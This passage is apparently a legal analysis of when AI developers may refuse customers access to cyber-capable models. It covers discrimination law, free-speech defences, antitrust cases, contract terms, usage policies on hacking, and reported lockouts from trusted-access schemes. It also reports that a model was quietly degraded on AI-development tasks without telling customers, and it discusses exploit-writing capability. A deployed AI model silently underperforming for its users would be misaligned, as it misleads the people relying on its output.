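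The restriction depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese citizen who works for an American bank in San Francisco can use Claude, while a Singaporean firm with only Singaporean staff can't if a company in Shanghai owns most of it. This makes a claim under § 1981 difficult. Courts have let companies with a racial identity, for example because of who owns them, sue under that law, but the company would have to show that Anthropic refused it because of race and not because of corporate control.

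California law is less clear. Section 51.5 of the Civil Code, a companion to the Unruh Act, forbids a business to refuse to sell to a company in the state because of the national origin or citizenship of its stockholders or directors. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Los Angeles might argue that Anthropic uses the location of its parent's headquarters as a proxy for those traits. Anthropic could reply that it cares which government can give the parent company orders, regardless of the shareholders' nationality. Anthropic's argument seems stronger given the policy's wording, but it would be weaker if Anthropic waived the bar for Shanghai companies with European shareholders, or if its reviewers treated Chinese names as a warning sign. No court seems to have ruled on the policy.

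### Would free speech protect a refusal?

A developer needs a constitutional argument only if a legislature orders it to provide a capability. It could then argue that its model's answers are the developer's own speech, and that the First Amendment stops the government from forcing it to speak.

The best precedent for a company's right to decline work is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado couldn't make Lorie Smith, a web designer, create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides had agreed that each site would be her original, customised expression, and that she would work for gay clients on other projects. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), finding that bakers who refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage had objected to the message and not to the customer.

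In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, but it sent the cases back without deciding whether the state laws at issue were valid. NetChoice, the trade association in that case, has since argued that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgement. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, not conduct.

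A developer shapes a model's answers through training and by choosing what the classifiers block. But nobody at the company writes the answers or reads them before they go out, whereas Smith was going to design each website herself. Justice Barrett raised this problem in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether any person with free-speech rights has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

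The argument is weaker still for exploits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because of what the program did when someone ran it. People want exploits for what they do, too. A court could also treat an equal-access law as a rule about conduct rather than speech, as the Supreme Court did in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) when it upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters.

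A developer that defends its refusals by claiming its model's output as its own speech may also be liable for harmful output. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband has argued in her suit against OpenAI that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defence.

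Courts have so far mostly avoided the underlying speech question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, making the claim most like the one a developer would make against an equal-access law. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* summarises xAI's complaint that the law would force it to alter the training, prompts and outputs of its model, Grok. The two sides then agreed to pause enforcement, as HR Dive reports, so the court didn't rule on the speech claim.

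xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools from making fake nude images of people. The judge refused to block the law but, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, didn't decide whether it violates the First Amendment. A second refusal in September rested on xAI's delay in suing and on the public interest, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court sided with xAI and put the law on hold.

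A recent ruling about social media from a federal court in San Jose might help developers that refuse requests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the decision and reads it as protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. A developer's refusal looks more like blocking, so the ruling might help if other courts accept that distinction and apply it to AI.

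### How other sellers refuse dangerous business

Sellers of hacking tools vetted their customers long before AI developers did. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an attacker inside a network, and screens buyers before granting a licence. Security testers have no legal right to a licence. Criminals still used pirated copies for years. In 2023 Fortra and Microsoft got a US court order to help take down servers running pirated copies, and Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of these copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

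Legally, Fortra's sale of Cobalt Strike is closely comparable to Daybreak Red or Mythos, since Fortra also sells a dual-use product to professionals and decides for itself who counts as one. In practice, the developer of a hosted model has more control, because Fortra's customers install Cobalt Strike on their own machines, where someone can copy it. A refusal can also disrupt an AI customer more than the lack of a specialist tool like Cobalt Strike would, because a programmer whose request is flagged by a classifier may lose help in the middle of ordinary work.

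Companies that sell exploits and spyware often choose the kinds of customers Anthropic is most cautious about. Israel's NSO Group says it licenses its Pegasus phone spyware only to government agencies it has vetted. NSO was free to choose its customers, but in 2021 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, saying that governments had used its tools against journalists and activists. An AI developer would find it harder than most exploit sellers to claim it didn't know about misuse, because it can monitor what customers do with a hosted model.

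Drug makers have refused on moral grounds to supply drugs for executions, a legal use. In 2011 Lundbeck began requiring US buyers of its sedative pentobarbital to promise not to pass it on for executions, and in 2016 Pfizer put similar limits on seven of its drugs. No law required the companies to supply the state governments that wanted the drugs. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after another manufacturer, Alvogen, complained that the state had obtained its drug by deception.

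These drug companies sold a product for most purposes and refused to sell it for one, as an AI developer does with a usage policy. Their policy was easier to enforce, because a prison is easy to recognise, while an attacker can send an AI developer the same request as a legitimate customer such as a bank. Their refusals also had limited effect. Some states bought drugs from small pharmacies that mix their own, and in 2024 Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas. A customer refused by an AI developer can similarly turn to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

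### Pressure for equal service

US banks also have wide freedom to turn customers away, but the federal government has begun to limit it. In August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), an order against "debanking". Debanking means refusing or restricting service because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank dislikes for political reasons. Under the order, banks are to base these decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Regulators were given 180 days to stop using a customer's effect on a bank's reputation in ways that could lead to debanking. The order doesn't give customers a right to sue. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) notes that the order covers more kinds of institution than an earlier "fair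 access" rule, which the Biden administration had put on hold.

The order applies only to financial services. If Congress copied its standard for AI, Anthropic's checks for Red Team Access would probably pass, because they concern the risk that each applicant poses. Anthropic would have more trouble defending its cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That work is lawful, so the company would have to show that it was avoiding a risk and not expressing a political view. (A government that buys the model for itself has other ways to apply pressure, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.)

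Several proposals in Congress address access to AI without creating a duty to serve. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, describes a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who press a provider to deny someone access because of their viewpoint. The provider would still be free to refuse. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to have a public charter, as national banks do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter by itself wouldn't oblige a company to serve everyone. National banks can still turn people away despite their charters, which is why the debanking order exists.

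The more direct proposals come from people worried about competition. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, compare AI models to the railways and telephone networks that past governments opened to all customers. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up that Anthropic cut off in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. They add that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, which already forbids some discrimination by large platforms, to generative AI.

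Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a model bill that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access and model versions, and would require developers to publish their policies on refusing service. The bill would still allow different tiers of service. A developer could therefore probably keep an access scheme with published criteria, but it would struggle to defend a closed list, like the first one for Mythos Preview, that excluded a bank similar to one already on the list.

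The draft exempts companies under the control of a "foreign adversary". The federal definition it borrows covers firms in which owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea hold at least 20%, so Anthropic could keep its ban on majority-Chinese companies. The exception for security is less clear. Ramzanali and Rajan say that the rule should account for misuse that creates security risks, but the draft says only that nothing in it requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, that means a developer doesn't have to guard against attackers, but it doesn't permit the developer to refuse customers in order to do so. Unless Congress changed the wording, a developer that refused the bank an exploit would have to persuade a court that the refusal was just and reasonable.

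## When can refusing to sell break competition law?

A refusal to sell, which lawyers call a refusal to deal, can break competition law when a dominant firm uses it to weaken competition. US courts rarely find such a refusal illegal, and when they do, it is usually because the firm gave up profitable business for no apparent reason except to harm a rival. EU law is stricter with a dominant firm that has opened a platform to other companies, though a good security reason may justify the refusal. Under either system, a developer that doesn't dominate its market can generally refuse to sell to rivals.

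### The US rule

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids a firm to get or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out instead of by offering something better. That is why the U.S. Supreme Court's *Colgate* decision protects only firms without "any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Having a monopoly is legal, and so is charging monopoly prices.

The leading example of a firm that broke the law by refusing to sell is Ski Co., which owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. A smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For most seasons since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a joint ticket. In 1978 Ski Co. offered to continue it only if Highlands accepted 12.5% of the revenue, well below its usual share. Highlands refused, and Ski Co. ended the ticket. Highlands then offered to buy Ski Co.'s daily lift tickets at full retail price and bundle them with its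 own. Ski Co. wouldn't sell, and one of its officials explained that "we will not support our competition". Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% in the 1976–77 season to 11% four years later.

In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a verdict that cost Ski Co. $7.5 million in damages. Ski Co. had turned away paying customers and couldn't give a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was giving up money in the short run to weaken its rival in the long run.

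The U.S. Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) concerned a telephone company that was required by a 1996 law to share its network with competitors. A customer of one competitor sued, saying that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The Court rejected the claim and gave three reasons for distrusting forced sharing. A firm that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. Making competitors negotiate may also help them collude.

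The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the Sherman Act forbids. Verizon differed from Ski Co. because it had never chosen to deal with its rivals, and because they wanted access to internal parts of its network that it didn't sell to the public.

One part of *Trinko* could help an AI company's customers. The Court thought a competition case against Verizon would add little because two regulators were already policing the company and had made it pay $13 million over the same failures. It said competition law is more worthwhile where no such regulation exists, and no US regulator currently makes AI developers share their models with rivals.

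Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* sets out the test that a federal court drew from these cases in *FTC v. Facebook*, which concerned Facebook's refusal to connect potential competitors' apps to its social network. A refusal is unlawful only if the monopolist previously dealt with the rival by choice and presumably at a profit, and still sells the product to similar customers. Ending the relationship must also suggest that the monopolist gave up short-term profit to harm competition, without a valid business purpose. The court read this last requirement to mean that harming competition must be the only conceivable explanation for the lost profit, so wanting to hold back a rival isn't enough. Slawson observes that almost any other explanation seems to protect the defendant from liability.

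### The EU rule

EU law forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. The traditional test for a refusal comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a refusal meets the test only if access is indispensable to the other company's business because there is no alternative, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in that company's market, and the dominant firm has no objective justification. The publisher lost because newspapers can reach readers by other means, such as post or shops.

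In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, made the test easier to meet when a firm refuses access to a platform it has opened to others. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and reserving charging stations, work on Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

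The court held that access to such a platform needn't be indispensable. If the dominant firm developed the platform intending to let other companies use it, a refusal can be an abuse when access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers. The refusal must still be capable of hindering competition, but it could meet that test even if Enel and its competitors had kept growing without Android Auto.

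Google's main defence was that it had no template, or standard software pattern, for charging apps. The court accepted that a firm may refuse for this reason if making the template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise the firm must make one within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee.

Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court found no real justification for Google's refusal but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. The court gave weight to the timing, because Google had kept JuicePass out while electric car sales were growing strongly. A few months without the best model could hurt an AI start-up in the same way.

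Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025) warn in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* that, under the judgment, a dominant firm is probably breaking the law if it opens something to outsiders and later hinders particular ones.

### What developers have refused to rivals

Anthropic has refused to sell to several competitors, although that matters under EU law only if Anthropic is dominant. One was Windsurf, which sold a coding tool that ran on Claude. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (Brookings, 2026) reports that OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf in April 2025 and that Anthropic decided in the middle of that year to cut Windsurf off. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also building up its own coding tool, Claude Code, which it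 hoped to sell to Windsurf's customers.

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to help train and test its own model. Anthropic gave commercial reasons in both cases and didn't claim either company was too dangerous to serve.

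The contracts allow such decisions. Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". Google more narrowly forbids customers to "develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI similarly forbids them to use its models' output to develop competing models. A company that sells a code scanner built on Claude could therefore break Anthropic's terms once Anthropic sells a scanner too, even if the company never trains a model. Anthropic doesn't enforce the clause against every competitor. Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, was still buying Claude in June 2026.

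Developers have good reason to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But that concern doesn't explain why Anthropic's clause also covers a company that only wants to find bugs in its customers' code.

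### A security start-up asks for the strongest model

Suppose a developer sells a code scanner that runs on its most cyber-capable model. A start-up sells a competing scanner and has paid for access to the developer's ordinary model for two years. It applies for access to the stronger model, offers the list price and meets the published security requirements. The developer refuses, citing the risk of misuse.

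The start-up must first show that the developer has enough power in some market. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the business market for AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In a 1945 ruling on the aluminium maker Alcoa, a US appeals court thought a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60% was, and said 33% was not. EU courts presume dominance at 50% and sometimes find it at lower shares, so a developer with 40% would face more legal risk there.

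The start-up would do better to argue for a smaller market, such as models that can reliably write exploits. That argument was strongest in April 2026, when Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend. It was weaker by December, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling such models to vetted customers and anyone could download GLM-5.3. The market may also disappear before a court decides the case. Highlands sued in 1979 and waited six years for the Supreme Court's decision.

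If the start-up can prove that the developer has a monopoly, a US court would look at the two companies' past dealings. The start-up has been a customer for two years, but it has never had the stronger model. The developer would argue that the request is new, like the one in *Trinko*. The start-up's case would be much better if the developer had supplied the stronger model and then withdrawn it, as Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf.

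The court would then ask who else can buy the model. If it runs only inside the developer's own scanner, it resembles the internal parts of Verizon's network, which Verizon did not market to the public. If other security companies can buy it, as some can buy Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models, it is closer to the lift tickets that Aspen Skiing sold to the public but refused to sell to its rival.

Finally, the start-up would need to show that the developer gave up profit to harm competition. Like Ski Co., the developer refused a sale at list price. But carrying an extra skier on a lift costs almost nothing, while each request to an AI model uses scarce computing capacity. If the developer could sell that capacity to someone else, it may have lost no money by refusing. The risk of misuse is a conceivable reason for the refusal, so the developer would probably win under the *Facebook* test, even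 if it was also pleased to keep the model from a competitor.

If an EU court found the developer dominant, it would first ask whether the developer had built the model only for its own use. If so, *Bronner* would apply, and the start-up would probably lose because it can use other models. If the developer had opened the model to outside companies, the start-up could rely on the Android Auto judgment. It would need to show that the model would make its scanner more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition. This seems achievable because the scanner's customers want it to find as many flaws as possible.

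The developer would then have to justify the refusal. The judgment refers to the security of the platform itself, whereas the danger here is that someone might use the model to attack other people's systems. A court might well accept that danger as a justification too, but it would probably want evidence. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns said it kept rival nails off the market because they were unsafe. The EU's lower court replied that this was a job for public authorities, which Hilti hadn't asked to act. The developer's argument is stronger than Hilti's, because the danger it wants to control comes from its own product.

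The developer might instead say that it has no safe way to supply this kind of customer, perhaps because the start-up's scanner lets end customers write their own prompts. The start-up would then be in a similar position to JuicePass, which needed a template that Google hadn't made. The developer could refuse if no safe arrangement were possible. Otherwise it might have to create one within a reasonable time, perhaps by limiting what end customers can ask. It could charge the start-up for doing so.

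### How to tell a safety reason from a pretext

*Aspen Skiing* shows how a court can expose a pretext, which is a reason a firm gives to hide its real one. Ski Co. said it couldn't accurately count how many joint-ticket holders used each mountain, but it counted skiers on its own three mountains to divide revenue among them. It complained that coupons were cumbersome but accepted them at another resort. When Highlands offered to pay an accounting firm to do the counting, Ski Co. objected that it couldn't "control" the audit.

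The start-up could look for similar inconsistencies in how the developer treats other customers. If the developer gave the model to a bank with weaker security than the start-up's, the risk of misuse doesn't explain why it refused the start-up. If it also turned down non-competitors with the same weaknesses as the start-up, the safety reason is more believable.

The start-up could also offer to reduce the risk, for example by letting the developer record every request, limiting access to named employees and paying for an outside audit. A developer worried about misuse should be able to say which danger remains. If it rejects every precaution without explanation, its refusal begins to resemble Ski Co.'s.

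The developer's internal documents could be the best evidence of why it refused. A risk assessment that its security staff wrote before the start-up applied would help its case, while an email from the sales team about customers leaving for the start-up's scanner would hurt it. Changing its explanation would also hurt, because although a firm can have several honest reasons, a court will be more suspicious of one that appears late. Google, for example, first told Enel that only media and messaging apps worked with Android Auto, and later cited security and the need to ration its engineers' work.

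Anthropic's treatment of customers who build AI is harder to judge. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly reduced the model's performance on tasks related to building AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic's stated aim was to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from improving their technology. Some developers suspected it wanted to keep the best technology for its own products.

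Both explanations could be true. The distillation Anthropic had reported in February makes its concern credible. The initial secrecy is consistent with both explanations, because a hidden restriction is harder for a copier to get around and harder for a customer to challenge.

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that some sceptics suspected Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it couldn't handle the extra demand, while the company said its motive was purely safety. A shortage of computing capacity would be a lawful reason to limit sales. In a lawsuit, a developer with such a shortage would be better off admitting it than claiming a safety motive that its own documents contradict.

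### When companies act together

Competition law is stricter when several firms agree to shut others out than when one firm refuses to sell on its own. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that joint action is more worrying. The Court also considered it easier to remedy, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms.

Madhavi Singh, writing in 2026 on the competition-policy site ProMarket, warns that Project Glasswing, the group that got Mythos Preview, could break this stricter rule. Google could use the model to secure its browser before competing browser makers could. The group included the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Singh also notes that members were to share information with one another, and worries that security could be a pretext for excluding competitors.

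These advantages don't by themselves show an illegal agreement. Anthropic could lawfully choose forty customers on its own, and the choice wouldn't become a boycott merely because the forty accepted. A claimant would need evidence that members helped decide whom to exclude, or that they used the shared information to compete less. The complaint about exclusion has also weakened since October 2026, when Anthropic let other organisations apply for Mythos.

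Singh suggests a fairly modest remedy. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to firms working together on medical supplies. A letter for Glasswing could have limited how long members had exclusive access and what they could share.

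### Should the law require more access?

Some of the 2026 disputes over access to AI models have been pursued outside competition law. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Fable 5 under the June export-control order, sued the federal government, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It did not claim that Anthropic had unlawfully refused to deal. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the European Commission planned to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available in the EU, which is a request rather than a competition inquiry.

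Brookings doubts that current US competition law would help a company that loses access to a model. It would prefer a ban on discrimination like the one Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted, but in March 2026 it thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law. It also concedes that a refusal may do little harm while customers can switch to another developer or a Chinese open-weight model. The greater danger is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might all shut out the same kinds of competitor. Ramzanali and Wheeler would also forbid developers to use customers' data to copy those customers' products.

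In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, published in 2024 before the Android Auto judgment, Zapata Sevilla argues that courts should apply a strict standard before ordering access. On this view, large technology companies spend heavily to compete for new markets, and they will spend less if rivals can claim a share of whatever succeeds. Their profits alone don't justify ordering access, because those profits also have to cover failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. Zapata Sevilla would relax the requirement that access be indispensable, but would find an abuse only when objective evidence leaves no explanation except a plan to exclude competitors. This is close to the US test in *Facebook*.

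According to Zapata Sevilla, the competition scholar Inge Graef makes the opposing argument that some firms are so secure that nobody is likely to replace them, so the law should protect competition among the companies that depend on them. AI developers don't yet seem that secure, since OpenAI lost its lead among business customers to Anthropic within about two years. This supports Zapata Sevilla's caution for now. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected the investment argument as a reason to keep the indispensability requirement for platforms that a dominant firm has opened to others.

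Forced access could also weaken safety. A developer that risks a large fine for each wrongful refusal may approve doubtful applicants. A judge who orders it to supply a hacking model would have to supervise the precautions. A ban on discriminating against competitors carries less risk than a general duty to supply, because competitors would still have to pass the same checks as everyone else.

A developer can reduce its legal risk by never opening its strongest model to outsiders. In the US, a rival would have no past dealings to point to, and in the EU, the developer could argue that the stricter *Bronner* test applies. It could keep the model inside its own scanner and sell only the results, but competing security companies would then have to use weaker models. In an April 2026 post quoted by The Decoder, Martin Casado, an investor who sits on Cursor's board, predicted that eventually only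 the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them.

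## What do the contracts and usage policies allow each side to do?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard contracts let them tighten a safeguard, change the rules or suspend a customer at little legal risk. A customer that dislikes the change can usually leave, but it has a weak claim to compensation unless it negotiated better terms before signing.

### How the documents fit together

A business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic accepts its *Commercial Terms of Service*. These make several other documents part of the contract, including the *Usage Policy*, the list of supported countries and extra terms for particular products. The *Usage Policy* also applies to people who buy Claude through a cloud company and to anyone using another firm's product built on Claude.

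The business is responsible for whatever its staff and clients do through its account. If an employee of a penetration-testing firm uses Claude to break into a server that the firm's client doesn't own, and the server's owner sues Anthropic, the firm must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The contract caps most claims by either side at the fees of the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't cover this duty.

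Any business customer must cooperate when Anthropic reasonably asks it to verify its identity and how it uses Claude. Trusted access adds further conditions, and an applicant for Red Team Access must supply such evidence before getting any access.

Developers can also add conditions for customers they have already approved. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reports that OpenAI gave individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber until 1 September to register a physical security key. Members who missed the deadline would go back to default access.

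Customers who buy through a cloud company still have to follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's terms for customers of Google's Vertex platform included its use policy (Anthropic, 2024). The cloud platform Databricks likewise reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. In 2024, Anthropic received data on Vertex customers' usage, such as the volume of requests, but not the requests themselves. Customers who want Mythos through Google's agent platform now have to share data with Anthropic.

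OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. A customer that negotiates a special promise should therefore have OpenAI agree in writing that the promise overrides the *Service terms*.

### What the policies say about hacking

Anthropic's cyber rules depend mostly on the system owner's permission. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a separate section on hacking that September. The current version forbids finding or exploiting flaws, bypassing security controls or installing monitoring tools without the owner's authorisation.

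It also bans creating malware and building tools for denial-of-service attacks, and neither ban mentions authorisation. But the section ends with an exemption for lawful security research, testing and tool development. The exemption applies if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's permission, or is working within a bug bounty or disclosure policy.

On a plain reading, the exemption covers the whole section, so a firm could write imitation ransomware to test a consenting client. The exemption would also seem to cover a denial-of-service test on that client, but Anthropic forbids those attacks even for vetted Red Team customers. A vetted firm therefore has to check the rules of its access scheme as well as the usage policy.

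OpenAI's rule is shorter and less clear. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to damage or break into anyone else's systems or property, and give malicious hacking as an example. They make no exception for cases where the owner consents, although penetration testers break into other people's systems with permission. OpenAI evidently means to allow this work, since it sells Daybreak Red for it. When it launched Trusted Access in February, OpenAI told users that the policies still applied and that destructive or unauthorised testing was prohibited, which implies that some authorised testing is acceptable. OpenAI can also grant a partner a written exception for a particular use.

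Neither usage policy requires a customer to prove in advance that a system's owner has given permission. A professional tester normally has a signed document listing the systems the client wants attacked, and should keep it in case the developer asks to see it.

However, the client's permission doesn't allow the tester to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI forbids this, and Anthropic forbids it unless Anthropic has authorised it in advance.

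Google and Microsoft have used more general language. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of other people's services. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, but the policy has no specific exemption for authorised testing. Microsoft's code of conduct for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud has banned content that supports unlawful attacks, such as delivering malware. The word "unlawful" leaves room for testing with consent. Microsoft has also required customers to apply before loosening its content filters.

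Open-weight licences vary more. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, comes with a policy that forbids creating malicious code, and Meta may end the licence of anyone it finds breaking the policy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence that doesn't restrict use. The MIT licence also offers no warranty, but later safeguard updates don't affect a copy of R1 that a penetration tester has already downloaded.

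### What the developer can change

Anthropic can change its commercial terms at any time. Changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if they are in response to a new law, and they aren't retroactive. Anthropic says it will email customers about changes to the main documents, including the usage policy. OpenAI also gave 30 days' notice of its latest usage policy.

Thirty days may be too short for a business that depends on the old rule. In its November update, OpenAI began requiring prior approval for any service that gives outsiders direct access to its models. A security firm that let clients send their own prompts to an OpenAI model would have had a month to get approval or redesign its product. The requirement doesn't apply to a firm that only uses the model to run a feature of its own software.

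With Trusted Access and the new rule for intermediaries, OpenAI again reviews some customers before they start. According to the policy's change log, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and until that November they had to register them. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations.

Withdrawing a model is also easy under Anthropic's terms, because they let customers use "the Services" and don't guarantee any particular model. Anthropic's developer documentation has offered at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Under the contract's separate termination clause, Anthropic may end the whole contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The customer may end it at any time.

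Suspension can happen faster. Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the rules, that its systems are at risk, or that the law forbids it to serve the customer. It may also do so if serving the customer would materially increase its costs. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

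Under the usage policy, Anthropic may also respond to a suspected violation with a milder penalty, by warning the customer or by slowing or limiting its access. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms, lists warnings and limits as additions in the November version, though a language model writes its summaries. These options could keep an honest tester from losing an account over one strange request. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

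OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had narrower grounds for suspension. The company could suspend a business customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the rules, or to prevent or end a security emergency. It also promised to try to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access promptly. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, as ConductAtlas shows, so current customers may have different rights. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also let the company suspend or cancel a customer's balance of purchased credits.

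None of these powers clearly covers rerouting, and Anthropic's commercial terms don't mention it. Anthropic can still argue that it never promised to answer every request with the model the customer chose, because the usage policy warns that safeguards may block or limit some outputs and the company supplies its models "as is".

OpenAI described rerouting in its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that API logs would show which model had answered, and that users could report mistakes through a feedback command. The logs are useful because a tester who doesn't know about the switch might conclude that a system is secure because a weaker model failed to break in. But OpenAI didn't promise to reply to reports or correct mistakes by any deadline.

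### The August 2026 withdrawals

Customers can also lose trusted access without breaking any rule. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, which, according to Axios, gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Around 19 August, users began reporting on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost access.

In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reports completing verification on 11 August and losing access eight days later. Another reports having access for one day. Several say they got no warning and that the verification page treated them as new applicants.

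A notice in the thread, evidently from OpenAI, said the cause was a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users". It said that these users would have to verify themselves again and that OpenAI had emailed them instructions. Several users report that the new check rejected them and that they couldn't restart it after three failed attempts.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says* (2026), a user reports losing trusted access after having it for more than a month. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical issue had removed the access and told the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and support then said that it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

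These are complaints from perhaps a dozen people, and they don't show how many others lost access or how many got it back. The security-key deadline doesn't explain the lockouts, since it was still almost two weeks away. One user turned on the required account security and was still locked out.

OpenAI's usage policies offer an appeal to customers who think it has made a mistake in enforcing them. The August users needed something different, because OpenAI hadn't accused them of breaking a policy. They needed someone with the power to restore an approval that OpenAI had already given, and the support staff in this account didn't have it. (Anthropic has an appeals form for disabled accounts, but its commercial terms provide only a general disputes procedure.)

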